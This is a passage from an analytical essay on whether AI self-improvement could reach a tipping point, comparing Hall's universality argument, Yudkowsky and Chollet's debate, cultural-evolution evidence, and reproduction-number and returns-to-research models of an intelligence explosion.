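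He also tried to keep speed out of the question. He predicted from the trend in computer prices that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware that cost no more. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He found it hard not to call such a mind more powerful than a human one. But if there are things it can never learn, running it faster won't enable it to learn them.

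Universality is not the same as a tipping point. A chain whose nth generation gains 10/n percent would pass Hall's test, although it grows far too slowly for an explosion. Another system might quickly reach a thousand times human ability and then stop at a ceiling. It would fail the test, but the ceiling would make little practical difference to the people living alongside it.

### The bootstrap fallacy

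When Hall wrote, many AI researchers thought it was a mistake to believe that a machine could improve itself without limit, and they called this the "bootstrap fallacy". The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the AI problem to study. Over the next fifty years, one learning program after another stopped improving, including Lenat's Eurisko. Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their makers had defined, and general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in.

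That division no longer holds. Large language models learn from text about almost every subject, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman standard by playing against itself. But AlphaZero's learning method stayed the same, and no program has yet kept improving its own method without stalling. The record of failure is much less discouraging than in 2007, though it could never have shown that every possible program must fail.

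A second argument for the fallacy comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Hall points out that people may have a ceiling too. They learn language in a fixed phase of childhood, for example, and settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world as adults. If there is a threshold, the comparison shows that some minds are below it, but not how far above chimpanzees it lies.

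The third argument is based on inductive bias, the assumption that some patterns are likelier than others. A learner needs such an assumption to get from examples to predictions. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what the learner can learn, while a weak bias keeps the learner general but makes it too slow for any problem of realistic size. Opponents of universality conclude that every usable learner has limited generality.

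Chollet argued in a similar way in 2017, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him with an example about coins in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for one kind of coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no preference. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

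(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads. On the 73 percent coin, it catches up with the fixed rule within a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is even more general. A person shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. None of these predictors has an advantage if every sequence is equally likely. But the real world is full of regularities, so a more general learner predicts much better there overall, even if it does slightly worse in some cases.

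Yudkowsky's example shows that some intelligences can be more general than others, but not that a usable learner can be completely general. The most general method he describes, Solomonoff induction, can learn any sequence that a computer program can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Hall is encouraged because nothing seems to prevent ever closer approximations. But these might also require ever more computation, and Hall calls the result "only suggestive".

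### Hall's case for a community of researchers

Hall thinks the gap between what humans and their closest relatives have achieved needs a difference in kind to explain it, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would be enough. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about five million years ago, but by 2007 only about 100,000 chimpanzees were left, roughly as many as the human babies born in eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than those of modern humans, but their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years, and they disappeared from Europe within 6,000 years of modern humans arriving.

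Hall finds the scientific community more convincing. A single scientist has a slow memory, grows old and dies, but the community keeps going. It has replaced its basic theories several times and has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. It can also escape a bad inductive bias. An individual may keep a wrong assumption for life, but among many people somebody will try a different one, as the geologist Alfred Wegener did when he proposed that continents drift. Hall argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates a whole community of scientists.

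Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it, with evolution perhaps another, but that the average individual mind may fall just short. He thought a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he considered consistent with roughly 1 percent of people becoming scientists or engineers. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off exponentially. Human-level AIs would have to match research scientists and form a community before their self-improvement could build on itself without limit. This is one reason Hall expected a slower takeoff than some writers feared.

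The numbers are shaky. On the usual scale, only about one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more, and the share of people who work in science depends heavily on how many such jobs a society pays for. Hall also notes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. His point about the community doesn't depend on these figures. A more serious problem is that the lack of a visible bound is weaker evidence than he suggests. Science has also achieved everything so far with human brains of much the same design, so it is a better example of open-ended learning than of designers redesigning themselves.

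### What human evolution suggests

In *Superintelligence* (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, they fill this niche because they got there first, and they are not especially well adapted to it. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, and technology took off very soon, by evolutionary standards, after humans became intelligent enough to start it. They therefore had little time to evolve far past that threshold.

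This is a good reason to expect that minds can be much more intelligent than human ones, but a poor reason to think that humans are at the tipping point. The threshold for designing an AI that starts a runaway may well be higher than the threshold for starting a technological civilisation. If humans were only just intelligent enough to start a civilisation, it would not be surprising if they were unable to design such an AI.

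Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses evolution to judge how quickly the returns to better minds shrink. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour spending the saved energy elsewhere, for example on the immune system, rather than on a larger brain. Since brains grew, he infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. The fossil record also shows no sign that each step took ten times as long as the one before. If each step had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up, but humans have no close competitor.

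He then imagines a mind that improves itself. Evolution increased intelligence at a fairly steady pace under steady pressure, so a mind that gets better at improving itself as it becomes more intelligent should accelerate. A mind too weak to make significant improvements would get stuck. He expects few minds to fall between these two cases, and thinks a runaway could start from a mind far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

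One reply is that selection pressure for intelligence was probably not steady. As hominids came to rely more on their wits, competition between them would have depended more on intelligence, so steady progress might have required increasing pressure. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that rising pressure could have made up for only a limited decline in the benefits of each improvement. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population. That is about 2 percent for an advantage of 1 percent, but one in 5,000 for an advantage of 0.01 percent, so improvements with tiny benefits would rarely have spread. He acknowledges that a tiny gain in intelligence could still have brought a large gain in offspring if everybody wanted to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer.

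That exception leads to a bigger difficulty, which is that evolution selected hominids for leaving descendants, not for skill at computer science. The fossil record may show that cleverer hominids did better, but it can't show how much better they would have become at designing minds. Yudkowsky argues from the same fact that, because people write programs with brains that evolved "to make bows and arrows", a mind built for programming should do it much better. That is plausible, but it concerns how good a designer can get and doesn't support the estimate of how fast the returns shrink.

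### Brains or accumulated culture

Some researchers attribute human success mostly to culture. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that people are clever because they share information within communities and across generations. The human brain gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years, and in their view these neurons evolved for learning from others and passing knowledge on, rather than for solving problems alone. The growth that Yudkowsky describes would then reflect the rising value of learning from others as there was more to learn.

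Culture can greatly increase a group's skills while brains stay the same. Suppose a group invents five new skills in every generation and forgets a tenth of its skills. Its stock levels off at 50, where it loses five and gains five. If better teaching cuts the loss to a hundredth, the stock levels off at 500, though nobody has become more inventive. So Hall may be wrong that the gulf between modern humans and Neanderthals requires a difference in kind between individual minds.

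Henrich and Muthukrishna note that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one independent inventor, which suggests that the ideas they required were already circulating. They also report a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 by Winkler and colleagues. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where surnames were more varied, a rough measure of how differently people thought. People with the same surname patented more in more diverse counties. To test whether diversity was the cause, Winkler and colleagues looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as foreign famines and the routes of railway lines.

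Other evidence on group size is mixed. According to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, researchers still disagree strongly about how population size affects culture, and historical studies do not always find a consistent relationship. But there is little doubt that technology depends on accumulation. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* counts something as a product of cumulative culture if no individual could invent it alone in a lifetime, and every modern AI system meets that standard.

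If culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, an AI with a better brain might not surpass humans by a similar margin. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the objection that the ability to pass on knowledge might be a one-time gain, and that going from none of it to a little could matter more than going from a little to a lot. He replied that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would still not understand linear algebra, even in a million years. He also doubted that humans have used up the gain, since they can't copy a skill from one head into another. He suggested that they may be "1% over the threshold", with most of the benefit of communication still to come.

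The linear algebra example shows that culture can't do everything, because a community needs members who can understand what it knows. Yudkowsky also uses the example to challenge the idea that humans have crossed a second one-time threshold. The idea comes from a Greg Egan novel in which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky observes that some people probably cannot learn linear algebra at all, and concludes that if there is such a threshold, humans are below it. A mind above it could quickly give itself new ways to represent almost any solvable problem. His view is stricter than Hall's, which was that only the average person might fall short. Neither view rules out people building a mind above the threshold.

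### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet applied the cultural view to AI in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI's reply quotes at length. He expected superhuman AI to come from civilisation as a whole, "not you, nor me, nor any individual", because civilisation draws on billions of brains over thousands of years, as well as books, mathematics and computers. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor, and could no more build something greater than itself than a person can. He argued that a clever human who grows up in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. He thought brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

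If he is right, the four-premise argument is about the wrong designer. A civilisation might be above the threshold even if none of its members is, and in that case a machine that matched one member would not be above it either.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of Go, which players had studied for many generations, building up knowledge in books, game records and schools. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started from only the rules and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes go well beyond what civilisation has achieved with a lot of effort, and Yudkowsky asked Chollet why designing AI should be different.

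The explanation is that a game of Go costs almost nothing to play on a computer and ends with a clear winner, while testing a new AI design can take a long and expensive training run. People also designed AlphaGo Zero using all the tools of their civilisation, and it did not design a Go program itself. The example refutes Chollet's general rule about individuals and civilisations, but it concerns the ability to do a task, while his conclusion is about the ability to design.

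Yudkowsky's argument about bottlenecks is stronger than Chollet's. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast, and who had computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to wait for their programs to finish, so he guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. If brains had never been a bottleneck, progress should not speed up at all, which is hard to believe. Chollet also called civilisation's progress linear. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, though he broadly agreed that science has not been speeding up in recent decades.

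Yudkowsky's evidence about groups is weaker. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team". According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, more than 50,000 people took part at least once, with several strong players coordinating and advising them, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine inefficiently. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence. Voting on moves is also a poor model of research, where one person can prove or test an idea and everyone else can use it.

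### Copies in place of a community

Once developers have one AI that can do a researcher's work, they can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. Each copy starts with everything the original has learned. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that multiplying the number of artificial researchers by about twenty might take hours if their owner gave them priority over other work, or weeks if it had to install new chips. Training that many more human researchers would take years.

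Chollet's objection is much weaker against an AI that can be copied. If no single mind can design its superior but a large community can, the limit on single minds does not stop an AI that can become a large community overnight. A model trained on human writing also starts with a good part of what civilisation knows, unlike a child raised in the jungle.

But a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, like the imagined company of Avas, so they are less diverse than a thousand people. Henrich and Muthukrishna stress that innovation depends on diversity as well as numbers, because most inventions combine existing ideas in a new way. The copies may also communicate too well. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds, each of which built on earlier ones. Groups that worked as three pairs and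 exchanged members twice got further than groups that worked all together.

A group in constant contact tends to settle on the first good solution, even if a slower route would lead to a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which were more than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 but largely disappeared for a century after Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. AI copies that shared every result at once could make the same mistake much faster. Developers could prevent this fairly easily by keeping some teams of copies apart. Making the copies think differently is harder, and may require training them differently.

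Yudkowsky believes that human science gains little from extra scientists, and how much a large team of AI copies would achieve also depends on why. Some of the explanations he considers are that people communicate slowly, spend years in school and work in clumsy institutions. AI copies would avoid much of this. Another is that each discovery has to wait for the previous one, in which case a larger team would spend most of its time waiting, whether its members are people or programs. He favours the first kind of explanation but admits that the sociology of science is not his field. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as an open question whether groups of copies can achieve more together than their members would separately. In today's AI teams, the gains often come from working in parallel, and the specialisation is often superficial.

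The starting level matters too. *From AGI to ASI* defines human-level AI by the median person, and says it is hard to deny that millions or billions of fast copies at that level would amount to superintelligence. On Hall's view, those copies might only get a lot of ordinary work done. The median person cannot design AI, and adding people to a team is unlikely to help if none of them can understand the problem. But real AI systems are better at some things than others, so the first one to reach the median at everything will already be far above it at many things, probably including programming. Hall's condition is therefore best applied to AI research alone. A system could meet it while still being worse than most people at something else.

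### Three ways to improve

*From AGI to ASI* compares the ways in which AI could improve itself with the ways in which humans became more capable. It distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Genetic improvement** changes the design. In humans this means genes, and in AI it means code, learning methods and chips.
- **Memetic improvement** works through culture, such as textbooks and tools. For AI it includes any output that saves later effort, such as a proof, a program or a piece of reasoning on which developers train the next model. AlphaZero improved in this way while its design stayed fixed.
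- **Cooperative improvement** comes from dividing up work. Specialists use fewer resources, and the savings support a larger group with room for more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned.

Human genes change slowly, so people owe most of their recent gains to culture and cooperation. This fits what Chollet and Henrich and Muthukrishna say about the last few thousand years. Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from the few million years before that, when the brain was changing. AI developers can change a design in days while drawing on an enormous stock of culture and running large teams. Humans have never combined culture and cooperation with fast changes of design, so we can't tell from their history how quickly the combination would work. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that changes of design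 could matter much more for AI than they have for *Homo sapiens*, and leaves open how large a part cooperation will play.

Culture could also hold AI back. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed an "abstraction barrier", which *From AGI to ASI* explains with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but all the science in it predated Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's models may likewise be confined to concepts that people have already formed. AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices is not a counterexample, because people had supplied the concepts and the question.

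The thought experiment compares one model with a whole civilisation, the same mismatch as in Chollet's objection. No individual with a pre-Newtonian education would have arrived at general relativity either. That took a community more than two centuries after Newton, with telescopes, laboratories and much new mathematics. A fairer test would give a large and varied team of such models the same instruments and let them learn from one another's results.

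## The tipping point as a property of the research loop

The tipping point may lie in the research process as a whole, rather than at some level of general ability in the designer, where Hall looked for it. On this view, whether gains grow or fade depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to find. The balance could tip at any level of intelligence, or never.

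### From atomic piles to AI

Alan Turing suggested the comparison behind this view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it. A neutron that enters an atomic pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were sub-critical, because an idea presented to one of them produces on average "less than one idea in reply". He thought a few were super-critical and turned one idea into a whole theory. He considered animals' minds definitely sub-critical, and asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine.

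Turing was counting ideas, not improvements in the ability to have them. A mathematician can develop a theory from a single remark without becoming a better mathematician. A uranium atom is the same in a small atomic pile as in a large one, so the threshold depends on the pile's size, purity and arrangement. This matters more for self-improving AI than it did for Turing's purpose. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 stacked graphite and uranium in layers until the reaction sustained itself.

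The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky applied the idea of a threshold to self-improvement in a 1966 Scientific American article. He expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people wrote programs with a genuine capacity to improve themselves. He couldn't tell how close this threshold was, but wrote that "once it is crossed the world will not be the same". He did not tie the threshold to human intelligence. But his condition is incomplete, because a program such as Eurisko can improve itself and still run out of improvements.

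Physicists describe a nuclear pile by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron adds to the next generation. This is the same quantity as the reproduction number. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky applied it to AI, with improvements in place of neutrons. When k is near 1, small differences in it have large effects over many rounds. The thousandth round of improvement is about 23,000 times smaller than the first if k is 0.99, and about 21,000 times larger if k is 1.01.

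Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes a different marker, the "crossover", after which a system's own efforts contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. The book defines the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. The loop need not tip at the crossover. AI has roughly doubled the total effort by then, but progress will still be slower than before if recalcitrance has tripled in the meantime. The loop could also tip earlier, while people still do most of the work, if AI's contribution is small but rising steeply.

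Chalmers noted that a system far below human level could start the same process if it could improve itself or design better systems. His theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, but nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote. He thought humans were still the clearest real case, and it was not obvious to him that any less intelligent system had this capacity.

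### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turned the comparison with atomic piles into a formula. His model covers a whole research system, including the AI, the people who work with it, their computers and their procedures for testing and releasing new models. Capability means how cheaply the system can do a fixed set of research tasks. Three quantities determine whether the loop tips:

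- **The recursive gain, a,** is how strongly a small rise in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **The surviving fraction, X,** is the share of that gain that gets through testing, review, training and release into the next system.
- **The hardening rate, S,** is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises.

Burtsev writes X and S as the Greek letters chi and sigma. X does not measure how independently the AI works. A laboratory where people check every result can have a high X if they check quickly and well, while a fully automatic one has a low X if most of its results fail their tests.

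A lucky discovery shows how the three combine. Suppose it puts a laboratory slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, and call the laboratory's normal speed of progress v. Research is harder further along the path, so without any feedback the lead shrinks at the rate v × S and lasts for an average time of 1/(v × S). While it lasts, the better AI speeds up research, and each unit of lead produces new lead at the rate v × a × X. Multiplying this rate by the time gives the total new lead from each unit of the old:

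R = (v × a × X) × 1 / (v × S) = aX / S

Epidemiologists estimate the spread of a disease similarly, by multiplying the number of people a patient infects each day by the number of days they stay infectious. If R is above 1, the lead more than replaces itself before it fades, and the loop has passed its tipping point.

The speed v cancels out, so in this simple model a company that doubles its staff and its computers makes faster progress but gets no closer to the tipping point, unless the new resources also change a, X or S. The delay before an improvement reaches the next system cancels out too, and affects only how fast the gains grow once the loop has tipped. So rapid progress is not evidence that a loop has tipped, and a loop that has only just tipped may look ordinary.

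### A loop that tips and then stops

Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of current methods at 1. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. For a capability of c, he assumes

X = 1 / (1 + e^(−10c)) and S = 2 / (1 − c)

X therefore starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI becomes better at getting its results into the next system. S starts at 2 and grows without limit as c approaches 1. With a recursive gain of 3, the reproduction number changes as follows.

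| Capability c | Surviving fraction X | Hardening rate S | Reproduction number R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (human-level AI) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

The loop reaches its tipping point at a capability of about 0.11 and stops amplifying at about 0.30, well before AI reaches human level. At first X rises faster than S, because the system wastes less and less of what the AI contributes. Once the system wastes almost nothing, X can rise only a little further, while research keeps getting harder.

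Human level is not special for any other value of a either. R is higher at 0.2 than at 0.5 whatever the gain, so the loop can never first tip at human level. This result depends on the curves Burtsev chose, and other curves would put the peak elsewhere. He describes his scenarios as illustrations and says that no direct measurements exist of the gain, how fast X rises or how fast research gets harder. The value of 0.75 for today is therefore also an assumption.

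He ran the model with four values of a and compared the results with a world in which AI does not help AI research. For that world, he assumed human-level AI would take 24 years, based on expert surveys, one of which had a median date of 2050.

| Recursive gain a | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
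| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The years are not forecasts, but they show that feedback can bring superintelligence decades closer even if the loop doesn't tip. With a gain of 0.5, the loop never comes close to tipping, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R stays below 1 from human-level AI to superintelligence, but that stretch takes 12 years instead of 72. Whether the loop tips determines whether a small lead grows or fades, but it is a poor guide to how much time people would have.

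Every loop in the table eventually drops below 1, because Burtsev fixed the limit of current methods in advance. A new method could raise that limit. If the limit rose from 1 to 2 when capability had reached 0.5, S would fall from 4 to 1.3 and the loop with a gain of 3 would jump from 0.74 to 2.2. AI progress might then consist of several bursts of amplification, each ending when researchers have exhausted a method.

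The loop may also run through several organisations. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other, which copies or buys the result. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that shared a lot went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones took 6.1 years despite having 25 percent more research effort. A company could therefore be right that its own loop is below the threshold even though the industry as a whole is above it.

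### The economists' measure of returns

Economists ask the same question in terms of returns to research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI can already do all the research on AI software and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed.

In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of research after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

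| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the work grows only by half. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

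Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. Progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1, and r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Burtsev's formula gives the same number here. If the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power λ and falls with the level of the software to the power β, then r is λ/β. If the number of researchers also grows in step with the software, λ corresponds to aX and β to S.

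Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research, which they can't do for a. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems. Eth and Davidson think these figures miss some gains, such as better ways of adapting a model after its main training, so they put r for today's AI at 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and the researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

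The result depends heavily on the adjustments. Each is a rough judgement that something matters by a factor of up to two, which is enough to move an estimate across the threshold. The figures make a tipping point hard to rule out, but they aren't strong enough to establish one.

Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If software at first doubled every month and r were 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Forethought estimates that AI would still become about 30 times as capable in the first year, roughly the pace of recent years from all causes combined.

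### Whether the present loop has tipped

Eth and Davidson's calculation applies only after AI has taken over all software research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for a condition that applies while people are still involved. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and computing power stay the same.

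Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link can keep the whole loop below the threshold. For AI research, the condition is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better software) > 1

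The return to research is the same quantity as r. Eth and Davidson in effect set the other two factors to a combined value of 1, since doubling the software doubles the research force in their scenario. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the current values of those two factors.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Making software 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. They take the return to research to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor of 2.7, or about 15 percent per point.

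Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of the effect by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The implied reproduction number is a little under 0.6, so the loop did not reach its tipping point during this period. Reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

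Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true reproduction number lower still. But two other uncertainties could raise it. An average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise, and they believe the effect per point is increasing. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the reproduction number over those eight would be about 1.1. The return to research is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the other estimates they list is ten times. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, would double the return and raise the reproduction number to about 1.2.

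Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a note published there, they call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is useful mainly for deciding what to measure. AI companies could track how much more research their staff complete with each new model, and see whether the gain per point is approaching 15 percent.

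A loop could also tip for only part of AI research. If AI gets better at improving one component of training but not another, progress will speed up until the other component accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work where AI can easily check its results. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

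### Whether scarce computing power can hold the loop back

The sharpest disagreement is about computing power. Better software lets an AI run more copies of itself, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. If extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, each improvement in AI will speed up research less than the one before, and the loop may never reach a tipping point.

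Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. The more easily a company could replace researchers with computing, the more it should have shifted its research towards computing. Economists call the strength of this shift the elasticity of substitution.

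Its value determines which condition a software-only explosion must meet. Above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough that the full value of r counts, so an r above 1 is sufficient. At exactly 1, computing power slows the loop without stopping it. The cut to a third in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies to this case, so an r of 1.4 would shrink to less than 0.5, while an r of 4 would still be above 1, at 1.3. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can raise. The loop could then run away only if each improvement made the next so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

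Their data gave opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted it directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which means thinking and computing could easily replace each other. Assuming that experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve, they then counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking brings no progress without extra experiments.

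Neither result deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. This especially weakens the second result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the method depends on tracking that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but such a large discrepancy suggests that people outside the companies know very little about it.

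The arguments about how research works are more helpful, though they don't settle the matter. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Many AI researchers working together could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from each result. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size.

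That last argument fails if the useful experiment size keeps growing. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a more capable model and may need to test ideas at that level. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and check. If so, small experiments would find mostly small improvements.

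Another possible reason for this pattern, Cunningham and colleagues note, is that companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that work on a large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for different methods. Past data can't show how well that search would have gone, because no leading company has had to try it. A simple first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

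A company can also add to its stock of chips. More capable AI brings in money, which buys chips, which help to make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one and finds that growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. No real quantity can become infinite, so this means only that the model's growth becomes unsustainable by then. The simulation does show that a loop held back by computing power may tip once it includes the factories that make the chips.

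### What the loop means for human designers

If the tipping point is a property of the research loop, the question about human intelligence becomes two questions. The first is whether people can build an AI that contributes to AI research, which they have already done. The second is whether that contribution is large enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and the answer depends on more than human intelligence.

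Human researchers without AI seem to be below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, as Thorstad found for drugs and transistors. People were intelligent enough to keep this process going for centuries, but it did not run away. Premise 3 therefore holds only if AI changes the loop, and an AI could be as intelligent as its designers without changing it.

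Human designers could build intelligence without starting a runaway. Suppose, using invented figures, that their AI matches the best researchers and has a recursive gain of 4, but only a fifth of its contribution reaches the next model, because people are slow to check it and experiments are scarce. If the hardening rate is 2, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.4. The gains from each improvement to the AI would then fade, even if it were useful in every other field.

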